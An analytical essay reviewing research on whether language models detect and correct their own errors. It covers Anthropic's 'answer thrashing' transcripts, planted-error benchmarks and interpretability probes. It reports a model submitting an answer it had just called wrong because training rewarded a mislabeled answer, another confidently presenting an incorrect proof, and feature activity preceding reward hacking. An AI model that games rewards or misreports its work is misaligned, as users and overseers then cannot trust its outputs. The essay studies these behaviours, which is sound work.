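The model wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and, soon afterwards, "AAGGH." It apologised for the confusion, gave the answer as 48 again, then wrote "NO" and the correct answer, 24. It then wrote in capitals that it had just typed 48 again.

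After more of this, the model wrote "OK I think a demon has possessed me" and proposed accepting 48 and moving on. It chose 48, wrote that it was joking, switched to 24 and then returned to 48. Finally it wrote, again in capitals, that it would type 48 in its response because its fingers were possessed.

The submitted response was short and calm. In it, multiplying both sides by −2 gave S = 24, but the next sentence gave the area as 48 cm² in the final answer box. The response did not mention the conflict, so a reader who saw only that text would have found a plain contradiction.

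### Where the 48 came from

During training, Opus 4.6 had received higher rewards for answering 48 on this problem because the *label*, the stored answer that the training software treats as correct, was wrong. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and it thinks the model had memorised the wrong answer but could still calculate the right one.

Because the label was wrong, the model earned the reward by giving in and submitting 48 at the end. It would have earned less if it had corrected its answer to 24.

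Anthropic's researchers looked for the memorised answer inside the model using *features*. These are patterns in the model's activations that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds and researchers try to label by meaning. An *attribution graph*, which estimates how features contribute to a given output, linked the "48" to a feature for saying "48". That feature was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything.

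They also used an *activation oracle*, which describes a model's activations in words. Given the activations at one token of the problem, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48". Such descriptions can be wrong, but this one matched the graph and the known error in the label. A more direct test would be to switch off the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then submitted 24.

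On this explanation, the calculation and the memorised answer compete each time the text reaches a point where the answer belongs, and the model often writes the memorised one. Once it has written "48", it can compare that number with the working above and write that it is wrong. As with the seahorse emoji, the comment comes after the error and does not remove its cause.

### Memorised words as well as answers

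Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, revised the explanation. Thrashing also occurred where no wrong label was involved, for example on variable names in code. The model would try to write one name, write another, notice the mistake and repeat it. Anthropic now attributes thrashing to memorised sequences of text in general, including memorised answers.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was around 70% less frequent in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. These rough figures would put the rate for Opus 4.6 at about 0.03%. Anthropic does not expect thrashing to be appreciably common in ordinary use of either model.

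The triangle transcript is also an extreme case. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a list with no items.

We can learn little from these figures about how well the models catch such slips, because a transcript counts as thrashing only if the model noticed one. A case where a model calculated 24, wrote 48 and carried on would not be counted. There is no comparison group of unnoticed slips, or of correct answers that the model wrongly rejected.

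### Panic, frustration and apology

Several emotion-related features were active during answer thrashing in Opus 4.6. One represented panic and anxiety. Another represented self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping, and was active in many thrashing transcripts. A third represented frustration and was active in some thrashing transcripts.

None of these reliably shows that an answer is wrong. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of training episodes, which makes it much more common than thrashing. It therefore lacks what Beckmann and Queloz call specificity.

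The feature for admitting mistakes looks more promising but is harder to interpret. It could respond to the mistake itself or help produce the phrase "I keep writing 48 by accident". Either way, it would be active in the same transcripts.

The frustration feature also appeared when the model was stuck without having made an error. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 was working on an integral, I, and arrived at I = I after several lines of valid algebra. It wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!", added "This is amazing", and remarked that the integral was so symmetric that every approach led back to itself. The written tone was closer to delight than frustration, so the feature doesn't always match the model's words.

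For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged the activations over 40 examples of thrashing. It measured *emotion vectors*, directions in the activations that stand for emotion concepts. The vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed and returned to normal when it recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse.

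A rise at the first wrong answer might come before the model's first comment on it, in which case the rise could be an internal signal of the error. But in all 40 examples the model went on to write angry or distressed text, so the vectors could instead reflect what it was about to write. Comparing these examples with errors the model never mentioned would help separate the two explanations. None of these measurements shows whether the model feels anything.

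Two longer runs show similar patterns outside thrashing. In the first, Mythos Preview had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. It quickly identified the problem as underspecified but tried anyway, writing "ugh" and "I'm stuck" while the "desperate" vector rose. The vector fell when the model decided to prove only a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. It reworked that approach 56 times, and the vector spiked again when it doubted the approach would work. In the end it confidently presented an incorrect proof.

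In the second run, the model had a simple question to answer, but the command-line tool it needed returned no output. It made 847 attempts, including some to recover the output by putting it in filenames and DNS queries. The "frustrated" vector peaked during the first dozen or so commands, while "desperate" rose slowly. The model labelled one piece of code "Desperate hack" and spent the end of the run redrafting an apology for having no answer.

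The model wrote about being stuck in both the run with the broken tool and the run with the impossible proof, but only the first ended with it admitting failure. Anthropic also reports that these vectors sometimes became more active before undesirable behaviour such as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. Anthropic selected these individual transcripts, so they don't establish how often the pattern holds.

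### Grading the comments

The cases differ in which parts of a comment the model got right:

| Case | Noticing | Locating | Repairing | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, seahorse | right | rejected each emoji first, the false claim only at the end | right at the end | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5, seahorse | right | right | right in the text, but the vote stayed "Yes" | vague: it "may be confusing this" |
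| Mistral Large, seahorse | right about each emoji | missed the false claim | wrong | wrong: "design variations" |
| Gemma 4 31B, episode title | right | right | none found | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, triangle | right, after first ticking the 48 | right | 24 in the working, 48 in the box | "by accident", then a demon |
| Claude Mythos Preview, inequality | right early on, dropped at the end | right: the problem was underspecified | wrong proof | right early on, dropped at the end |
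| Claude Mythos Preview, broken tool | right | not reported | none possible; it apologised | not reported |

The triangle case is the hardest to grade. "By accident" is roughly right, because the 48 did not come from the calculation, but it gives no cause. The demon is a joke or a figure of speech, and it doesn't refer to the wrong label, which the model had no way of seeing. When Anthropic later interviewed Opus 4.6, one instance described the problem better, as something outside the model's reasoning overriding its computation. But Anthropic had shown a draft of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed, so the model may have taken that explanation from the researchers. Testing whether models can generally report the causes of their failures would require cases where the true cause is known and the model hasn't read about it.

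The grade for repairing depends on which part of the response counts. The model stated the right area several times, including in the text it submitted, but then put the wrong area in the box.

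## Experiments on whether models catch their own errors

The seahorse and triangle transcripts can't show how often models catch their errors. To measure this, experimenters can either plant an error in a model's text, so that they know what is wrong and where, or collect mistakes that the model made itself.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error once in the model's own text and once in a user's. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers that show which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. An experimenter who can edit that text can insert words and mark them as the model's.

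In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model continues from a turn that already contains "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. In Tsui's example, the model ended its turn without comment in the first condition, but told the user that 3 was incorrect in the second.

A model that corrects the user's error must know enough to correct it. If it leaves the same error standing in its own text, it had the knowledge and didn't use it. Tsui measures the gap as follows:

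blind spot = 1 − (share of right final answers after an error in the model's own text) ÷ (share after the same error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well whether the error is the user's or its own, and 1 means it never recovers from its own errors. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer on 65.2% of school maths problems when the error was the user's and 1.9% when the error was its own, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.97.

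Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that answer without first writing a long reasoning trace. The average blind spot was 64.5%. These are the average shares of right answers on the three sets of problems:

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own text | Own text, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
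| 448 harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models in the study, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It did worst on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was 57%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because the model corrected almost every error on those questions when the error came from a user.

But the two conditions differ in more than who made the error. A user who sends a question with an answer attached seems to want to know whether the answer is right. When the model's own turn already contains a complete answer, the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

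The scores also counted only final answers, so a model that reached the right answer without comment got the same credit as one that wrote "wait, that's wrong" before reaching it.

### What adding "Wait" does

For the last column of the table, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error and let the model continue. The blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, which would take it from 64.5% to about 7%.

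Some of this improvement probably comes from keeping the turn open, since a model is unlikely to stop right after "Wait". The choice of word also matters, because the models solved almost 80% of the school maths problems with "Wait" but about 60% with "But" or "However", which also keep the turn open. All three words suggest that something is wrong, so it would be useful to compare them with a neutral word such as "So".

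Tsui supplied the word "wait", so it did not result from the models' own evaluation, but the models usually corrected the error after it. Even a "wait" that a model writes purely out of habit could set off a real check. A good repair after "wait" is evidence that the model can evaluate its attempt, but that evaluation may have started only after the word.

Every attempt in the benchmark was wrong, so "Wait" was always appropriate. The experiment therefore doesn't measure false alarms, including how often the same word would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

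Tsui also counted how often models wrote seven correction markers: "wait", "but", "however", "no", "hold on", "alternatively" and "hmm". On the school maths problems, models wrote 179.5% more of them after a user's error than after their own, and on the harder problems they wrote 73.6% more.

This difference probably comes from the text used in post-training. In several well-known collections of example answers for ordinary chat models, the median example contains no correction markers. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 markers per example. Part of this gap exists because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, and markers such as "but" also have many other uses. Tsui tested the explanation by training a model on 5,306 of the reasoning examples, which reduced its blind spot by 76%.

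Reasoning models had small blind spots or none. After a planted error in a school maths problem, QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" 73% of the time. Qwen3-32B can run with or without a reasoning trace. Averaged over the three sets, it recovered from 4.5% of planted errors without a trace and 79.3% when "Wait" was added, so it could correct most of the errors without a trace but rarely did so unprompted. With a trace, it recovered from 89.4%.

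### Copying the claim into another slot

Unlike Tsui's study, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) counted a success only when the model identified the incorrect claim and rejected it.

The researchers planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's "thought", the part of its turn that holds its working. The model then continued for two turns, and the researchers kept only the tasks in which it had not flagged the claim. Next, they asked it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. In every condition except the baseline, they inserted an exact copy of the claim before this request, presented as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory, and left the original in place.

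This is a form of prompted review because the models were asked for an audit. The researchers also selected tasks on which the models had already failed, so the percentages don't estimate how common the problem is.

In 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type, at least one kind of copy produced a statistically significant rise in explicit correction. These rises ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points, and nine of the ten combinations remained significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Each combination had only 30 tasks, so a single task moves the result by 3.3 points, but some of the effects were far too large to be due to chance. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B rejected the claim in 0 of 30 baseline tasks and in 28 of 30 when a copy came from the user.

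Chen and colleagues tested whether a second copy of a faulty claim prompts correction simply by showing which claim is wrong. They gave Qwen2.5 72B maths problems and put the second copy inside the model's own thought. Repeating the claim there raised explicit correction only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% when the copy was in memory.

Other controls fit less well with the paper's emphasis on roles. Qwen reached 33% with a copy in plain brackets and no role attached, and 30% with a copy in the system's slot under a meaningless tag. With the tag "retrieved" in the same slot, it reached 63%. For this model and these problems, the meaning of the label seems to have mattered more than the slot.

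Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs to treat the claim as a separate object, which they call "addressability". It can easily write "the memory says 96, which is wrong", but has had little practice picking out a statement from its own working. In support of this, they found that Qwen named the wrong claim in only 3% of tasks when they replaced the audit request with a general warning that previous thoughts might contain errors.

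The silent corrections are the most useful part of the study for anyone who grades answers. Chen and colleagues rescored the maths tasks for whether the final answer was right:

| Model and condition | Named and rejected the claim | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, audit only | 17% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, copy in memory | 70% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, audit only | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, copy from calculator | 3% | 87% |
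| Llama 3.3 70B, copy in memory | 87% | 57% |

None of the changes in final answers was significant. With the audit request alone, Llama never mentioned the planted error but got 21 of 30 answers right. A grader who looked for comments would have concluded that Llama always missed the error. With the copy in memory, Llama rejected the claim in 26 tasks but gave the right answer in only 17, so in at least nine tasks it identified the error and still got the answer wrong.

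### Three outcomes after a corrupted step

Yee and colleagues had already found that explicit and silent recoveries respond differently to the size of a planted error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied the same two kinds of recovery on a much larger scale and also counted the cases where the error spread.

They had Gemma 2 9B solve problems from three collections and kept the solutions that were right. In each, they altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or swapped a plus for a minus. Others confidently asserted a wrong option or ruled out the right one. The 21,238 continuations fell into three groups:

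- In *silent bypass* (45%), the model carried on as if the altered step weren't there and reached the right answer.
- In *self-correction* (27%), it said that something was wrong and recovered.
- In *error propagation* (28%), it followed the altered step to a wrong answer.

The 27% figure is shaky because a language model sorted the continuations, and its decisions depended heavily on its instructions. Jia and Mu tried four versions of the instructions on the 15,336 continuations that did not end in error propagation. Depending on the version, the model classified between 4% and 89% of them as silent.

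Two people also labelled 500 continuations without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on 97% but with the original labels on only 76%, mostly because they labelled as silent bypass what the judge had labelled as self-correction. The version of the instructions that best matched their judgement was the one that gave 89% silent. Under that version, at most about 8% of all continuations contained an explicit correction. The disagreement between the people and the judge seems to support Yee and colleagues' decision to label by hand.

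The figures for error propagation are firmer, because they depend mainly on whether the final answer was wrong. They vary a great deal between the collections:

| Problems | Model's accuracy before any alteration | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
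| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu attribute the trend to difficulty. The kind of alteration also differed between the collections, so they ran further tests to separate its effect from that of difficulty. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations for school maths but 64.5% for a harder arithmetic task.

If they are right, a missing comment means different things on easy and hard problems. On an easy problem, the model may have worked out the answer without using the faulty step, while on a hard one it may have accepted the step.

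In Jia and Mu's school maths experiment, Gemma recovered from about 96% of its altered steps, while Tsui's models recovered from 18% of the errors in their own text. The models differ, and Jia and Mu used only problems that Gemma had already solved. The point at which the model takes over probably matters as well. Jia and Mu cut the text straight after the altered step, so the model could still do the remaining work correctly. Tsui's faulty solutions ran on to a wrong answer, so the model had to go back over a problem that already had an answer. Neither percentage is a general rate of recovery from errors in school maths.

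### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a theory of why models treat their own errors differently. They describe an error as a disturbance in the model's activations and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes.

Let h_t be the activations at step t. The matrix J_t describes how a small change in h_{t−1} changes h_t. Multiplying the matrices for all T steps gives

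F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

which describes what happens to a small disturbance over the whole text. The *spectral radius* of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, applying F again and again shrinks any disturbance to nothing. If it is above 1, some disturbances grow. The theory claims that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then persists and makes the wrong continuation look right.

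The proof makes three main assumptions:

1. No single step magnifies a disturbance beyond some fixed limit.
2. The activations at each step equal those at the previous step plus a smooth function of them and the text so far.
3. The largest eigenvalue of F is not a repeated one.

The second assumption is doubtful. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, this kind of addition links one layer to the next only within the same token. Each new token starts from its own list of numbers.

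The proof also doesn't match the experiment. It treats a model's own error as a disturbance in its activations and a user's error as fixed words in the text, but Tsui's planted errors were fixed words in both conditions.

The theory's account of "Wait" has a further problem. It gives each correction marker a strength κ between 0 and 1, according to how much it disturbs the activations, and states that the marker works only if

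κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

But a blind spot requires ρ to be at least 1, and then the right-hand side is zero or negative. With ρ = 1.5, for example, it is −0.2. Any word that disturbs the activations at all would meet the condition, so the formula can't explain why "Wait" worked better than "However".

Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions came close to measured blind spots on four models. Their theory is so far unconfirmed. It would be interesting if others confirmed the result, but that wouldn't fix the problem with the argument.

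### When someone asks for a review

Early studies of models' own mistakes mostly prompted the models to review their work, and the results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that asking a model to review its reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The same year, Tyen and colleagues reported that the best model they tested found the mistake in a piece of reasoning only 52.9% of the time. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and concluded that self-correction worked mainly when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code.

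These findings describe the models of their time, and "cannot" is now too strong. Gemma 3 improved on trivia questions after a review, although recalling a fact is a different task from checking an argument. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b named the planted error in 77% of tasks when simply asked for an audit, and DeepSeek-R1 named it every time in a small additional test. But those tasks always contained an error, so they didn't test whether the models would leave correct reasoning alone, which was the difficulty in the older studies.

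Chen and colleagues also tried established review methods, including Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer and then rewrites it. Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's rate of explicit correction from 32% to 63% but lowered Qwen2.5 72B's from 30% to 7%, because Qwen tended to solve the problem again without mentioning the faulty step.

Li proposed dividing self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Li had each model predict where its error was and then gave it that location as a hint, but did not score the models' ability to locate errors.

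With the hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 15%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. A model that misidentifies the faulty step may then change a correct one. According to the paper's summary, hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 in 30 to 8.

Li also let the models check and re-solve each problem over up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors this way and Claude 3 Haiku 61%. This sounds like a large benefit from reflection, but repeated attempts alone could produce something similar. If p is the chance of success in one round, the chance of at least one success in three independent rounds is

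1 − (1 − p)³

With the single-round rates of 27% and 29%, this gives 61% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for Claude 3 Haiku. Neither model needs to have detected an error to reach these rates. In practice, a model would also have to identify which of its attempts to keep.

The paper's most striking claim is that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves because their errors are "deeper". DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and corrected only 5 of its 30 errors (17%). But the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors as deep or shallow, and no human checked the labels. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were old when the paper appeared in January 2026. The division into three skills is useful, but the specific rates are weak evidence about current models.

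### Reflection that nobody asked for

Reasoning models often find an answer, then write "wait, let me check" and go over the problem again. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what this rechecking achieves. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every answer in each trace, and the researchers compared each answer with the one before it.

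More than 90% of these reflections ended with the same answer they started with, whether it was right or wrong. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly under 2%. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% is a share of all reflections, most of which may follow right answers and so have nothing to correct. It can therefore be much lower than the share of errors that reflection fixes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, each with three reflections, and its first answer is right in 800. If reflection fixes 30 of the 200 wrong answers and spoils none of the right ones, accuracy rises by 3 points. Only 1% of the 3,000 reflections are corrective, but they fix 15% of the errors, which is a low rate but not a negligible one.

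Kang and colleagues also count only what happens after the first complete answer. If a model writes "wait, I dropped a minus sign" halfway through its working and fixes the mistake, they treat the correction as part of the "first try". The study therefore shows that models rarely overturn a finished answer, but not how often they correct a step before reaching one.

The models reflected more on the easier problems, where there was less to correct, which favours the view that reflection is partly a habit. If a suspicion of error were the main trigger, we'd expect more reflection on the harder ones. But the models may have reflected less on hard problems simply because they used up more of the trace before reaching any answer.

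In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied changes of approach in the middle of a trace. They trained small models on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and saved copies at regular intervals during training. They then searched more than a million traces for places where a model wrote something like "wait, let's re-evaluate" and switched to a different strategy.

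d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found such shifts in about 6.3% of traces, and those traces were usually less accurate than the others. Shifts did not become more common as training went on. They conclude that the shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning and don't reflect a built-in ability to self-correct.

The lower accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion. A model may change its approach because the first one was failing. Similarly, people who visit a doctor are less healthy on average than people who don't, but doctors needn't be the cause. A fair comparison would be between traces that shifted and traces that had gone equally wrong but did not shift.

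In a stricter test, the researchers looked for problems that earlier copies of a model had consistently failed, with few shifts, and on which a later copy did clearly better in the traces where it shifted. Such cases were extremely rare. This counts against the popular idea that a sudden "aha" lets a model solve a problem it couldn't solve before. It is weaker evidence about ordinary corrections, such as fixing a sum in a problem that the model could already solve some of the time.

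They also made models reconsider, much as Tsui did. After the model had answered, they ran it again with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". To decide when this was worthwhile, they used *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The entropy H is 0 when one token has all the probability, and high when many tokens have similar probabilities. Having the model reconsider when entropy was high improved accuracy on a standard set of maths problems by 8.4 percentage points.

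Unlike Tsui's result, this one includes right answers that the added line might have made wrong. But the researchers chose the uncertain cases by the entropy of the first run. When the software picks tokens at random, some runs go badly by chance, and a second run would then tend to do better even without the added line. Testing a second run without it would show how much the line contributed.

The models in this study had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the smallest solved only 35% of the maths problems after training. The models were also invited to reconsider in their instructions, so even the 6.3% was not entirely spontaneous. Kang and colleagues tested much larger models, including the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, so their results are a better guide to full-scale reasoning models.

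### Planted errors compared with real ones

Planting an error lets experimenters keep everything else the same, as Tsui did. With a model's natural mistakes, they often can't tell whether the model failed to check or didn't know the answer.

But a planted error may be nothing like an error the model would make. As Jia and Mu point out, no model spontaneously writes "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus" in the middle of its reasoning. The model might correct the sentence because it is odd, not because it is wrong. Planting sentences that are equally odd but true would help to separate the two. If the model rejected those as well, it would be responding to the oddness.

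A model's own mistakes are realistic but harder for it to catch, since whatever caused the mistake can also mislead the check.

Tsui's study tested this directly with three small models that had made errors in maths or factual questions and left them uncorrected. Tsui showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them, and the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Llama 3.1 8B corrected about 10% of its own maths errors in one set, compared with 65% of the planted errors in school maths.

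Some of this gap is due to the difficulty of the problems, since the models' own errors included attempts at olympiad questions. Without the two hardest sources, the rate for Llama rose only to about 12%. Tsui treats these figures as a minimum, because a model was certainly able to fix the errors it corrected and may or may not have been able to fix the rest. The figures also show why the 64.5% blind spot is not an estimate of how often models miss their errors in ordinary use. Attributing an error to the user helped a great deal when the error was planted, but only slightly when the model had made it itself.

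An experimenter could combine the strengths of both designs by using a model's own wrong answers to questions it usually gets right. If a model answers a question correctly in eight of ten tries, planting one of the two wrong answers back into its text would test whether it catches a realistic error on a question it can answer. Planting one of the right answers in the same way would give the false-alarm rate.

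The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Most of Tsui's blind-spot results come from models that answer without a reasoning trace, and the few reasoning models in the study already behaved quite differently. The 64.5% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for the leading models of late 2026.

Outside researchers may have difficulty repeating the test on those models because it requires writing the beginning of the model's turn, which Tsui notes most closed models don't allow.

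## What happens inside the model when it notices an error

The text of a response can't settle what made a model write "wait". Researchers therefore read and change the model's activations. They use four main methods, and none is conclusive alone:

| Method | What researchers do | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probe* | Train a simple classifier to predict something from the activations | The activations carry the information | Whether the model uses it |
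| *Activation patching* | Copy activations from one run of the model into another | These activations can change the output | Whether the model needs them |
| *Ablation* | Switch off part of the model, or replace its activations with an average | The behaviour depends on that part | What the part does, since other behaviours may depend on it too |
| *Steering* | Add a chosen direction to the activations | The direction can push the output one way | Whether the model relies on it when left alone |

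An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because another part of the model may do the same job.

### Two sources of confidence

Kumaran and colleagues start from a distinction in research on human decisions. In a *first-order* system, one signal both selects the answer and determines the confidence in it. A language model of this kind could base its confidence only on the probabilities of its answer tokens. In a *second-order* system, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer, so the evaluation can contradict the choice.

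In earlier work, the researchers had found what looked like such an evaluation at the *newline*, the token that starts a new line after an answer. The activations there influenced the confidence the model later stated. A model's activations at any token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, and the newline is the first token after the whole answer. The new study tested whether the same activations also help a model detect and correct its errors.

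The trivia experiment with Gemma 3 27B had three steps:

1. The model answered in a few words, without reasoning, and chose one of ten phrases for its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. A new prompt showed the model the question and its answer, then a newline, then a request to verify the answer with a single letter, Y or N.
3. The researchers showed the model its verdict and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

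The activations were recorded at the newline in the second step. The request to verify comes after that newline, so it can't have affected them.

### How far to trust a flag

Gemma had accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, and 75.5% of its first answers were right. These figures also give the chance that an answer is wrong once Gemma has flagged it. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
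|---|---|---|
| Total | 755 | 245 |
| Flagged as wrong | 755 × 0.02 = 15 | 245 × 0.32 = 78 |

About 84% of flagged answers are wrong (78 ÷ (78 + 15)). The published rates are rounded, so the true figure could be between about 80% and 88%.

The figure also depends on how often the model is wrong. If Gemma had answered 95% of the questions correctly and flagged right and wrong answers at the same rates, it would have flagged 19 right answers and 16 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so most of its flags would have been false alarms. The absence of a flag is less informative, since about 18% of the answers Gemma accepted were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all its answers.

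Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. The new answers were right only about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had flagged the old ones.

### What predicts a flag

To find out what the verdicts depend on, Kumaran and colleagues compared several predictors using *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC of stated confidence is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged answer has lower stated confidence than a randomly chosen accepted one, with ties counting as half. A predictor no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

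For example, suppose two flagged answers have confidences of 0.3 and 0.6, and three accepted answers have 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The flagged answer has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

These are the results for Gemma's wrong answers:

| Predictor | Which wrong answers will Gemma flag? | Which changed answers will be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer tokens | 0.48 | 0.52 |
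| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the newline activations | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The first column covers only wrong answers, so a difference between right and wrong answers can't explain its results. Token probabilities did not help predict which errors Gemma would flag, which is hard to reconcile with a purely first-order account.

But the same probabilities did predict whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the 0.74 for stated confidence. As in the invented syllable example, Gemma's probabilities contained a usable sign of error, but its verdicts mostly followed something else.

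The researchers trained the probe to predict Gemma's verdict, which may be mistaken, so the 0.96 doesn't measure how well the probe detects wrong answers. Across all answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured Y over N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The newline seems to hold an early version of the verdict, including its mistakes.

The researchers tested whether this early verdict reflects only how hard the question is. They had Gemma answer each question 20 more times and used the share of right answers to measure how reliably it could recall the fact. They then trained another probe to predict this share. Its direction in the activations was almost perpendicular to the verdict probe's, with a *cosine similarity* of 0.007 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A control that used only the words and lengths of the questions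 and answers predicted the verdicts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56.

There is weaker evidence that the newline activations predict which errors Gemma can fix. Their AUROC of 0.61 is not far above chance, and the control that used only words and lengths reached 0.59 for predicting whether the second answer would be right. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, the result was 0.68. Gemma's result was much better, at 0.86, on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the directions that predicted success were almost unrelated between the two tasks, so they aren't a general signal that the model can fix an error.

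### Restoring and removing the signal

To test whether Gemma used the newline, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input numbers for the answer tokens with averages from other questions. Gemma then had almost no information about which answer it was judging, and its d′ on 1,000 questions fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Next, they restored the original activations at one token and one of the model's 62 layers at a time:

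| Token restored | Best layer | d′ after restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Newline | 30 | 0.89 |
| Last token of the request to verify | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the newline alone recovered (0.89 − 0.09) ÷ (1.17 − 0.09), or 74%, of the lost ability. Restoring the next token recovered none of it, even though a probe could predict the verdict from that token too.

The order of the layers suggests that an evaluation begins at the answer and passes through the newline to the end of the request, where the model gives its verdict. But the newline could instead carry a copy of the answer that later layers evaluate, and restoring that copy would also restore the verdict. The patching result alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the probe's close match with the final verdict favours an evaluation at the newline.

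Ablating the newline in Gemma, by replacing its activations with an average, had almost no effect on error detection at any layer. Doing the same to the last answer token at layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and ablating both tokens lowered it to 0.31. The newline activations are therefore sufficient for much of Gemma's error detection but not necessary for it, apparently because the last answer token carries some of the same information.

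The signal is also less general than this suggests. On the sentence task, the researchers limited their analysis to pairs where neither sentence implied or contradicted the other, because Gemma accepted nearly all its answers on the rest. Even on those pairs, Gemma's d′ was only 0.53. A probe trained on the sentence task predicted trivia verdicts well (0.93), but one trained on trivia did poorly on sentences (0.59).

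### From confidence to "wait"

Gemma gave its verdicts because the researchers asked for them. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to use a similar signal unprompted to trigger *backtracking*, where a model breaks off a line of reasoning to revise or recheck it.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, provide some support for this. They studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its trace, the researchers added an unfinished sentence that asked for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They then computed a direction from the activations:

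v = average activations at high confidence − average activations at low confidence

Subtracting this direction just after a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or similar by 36 to 42 percentage points. Adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points. The researchers had derived the direction from stated confidence alone, so its effect on backtracking suggests that stated confidence and backtracking share some internal mechanisms.

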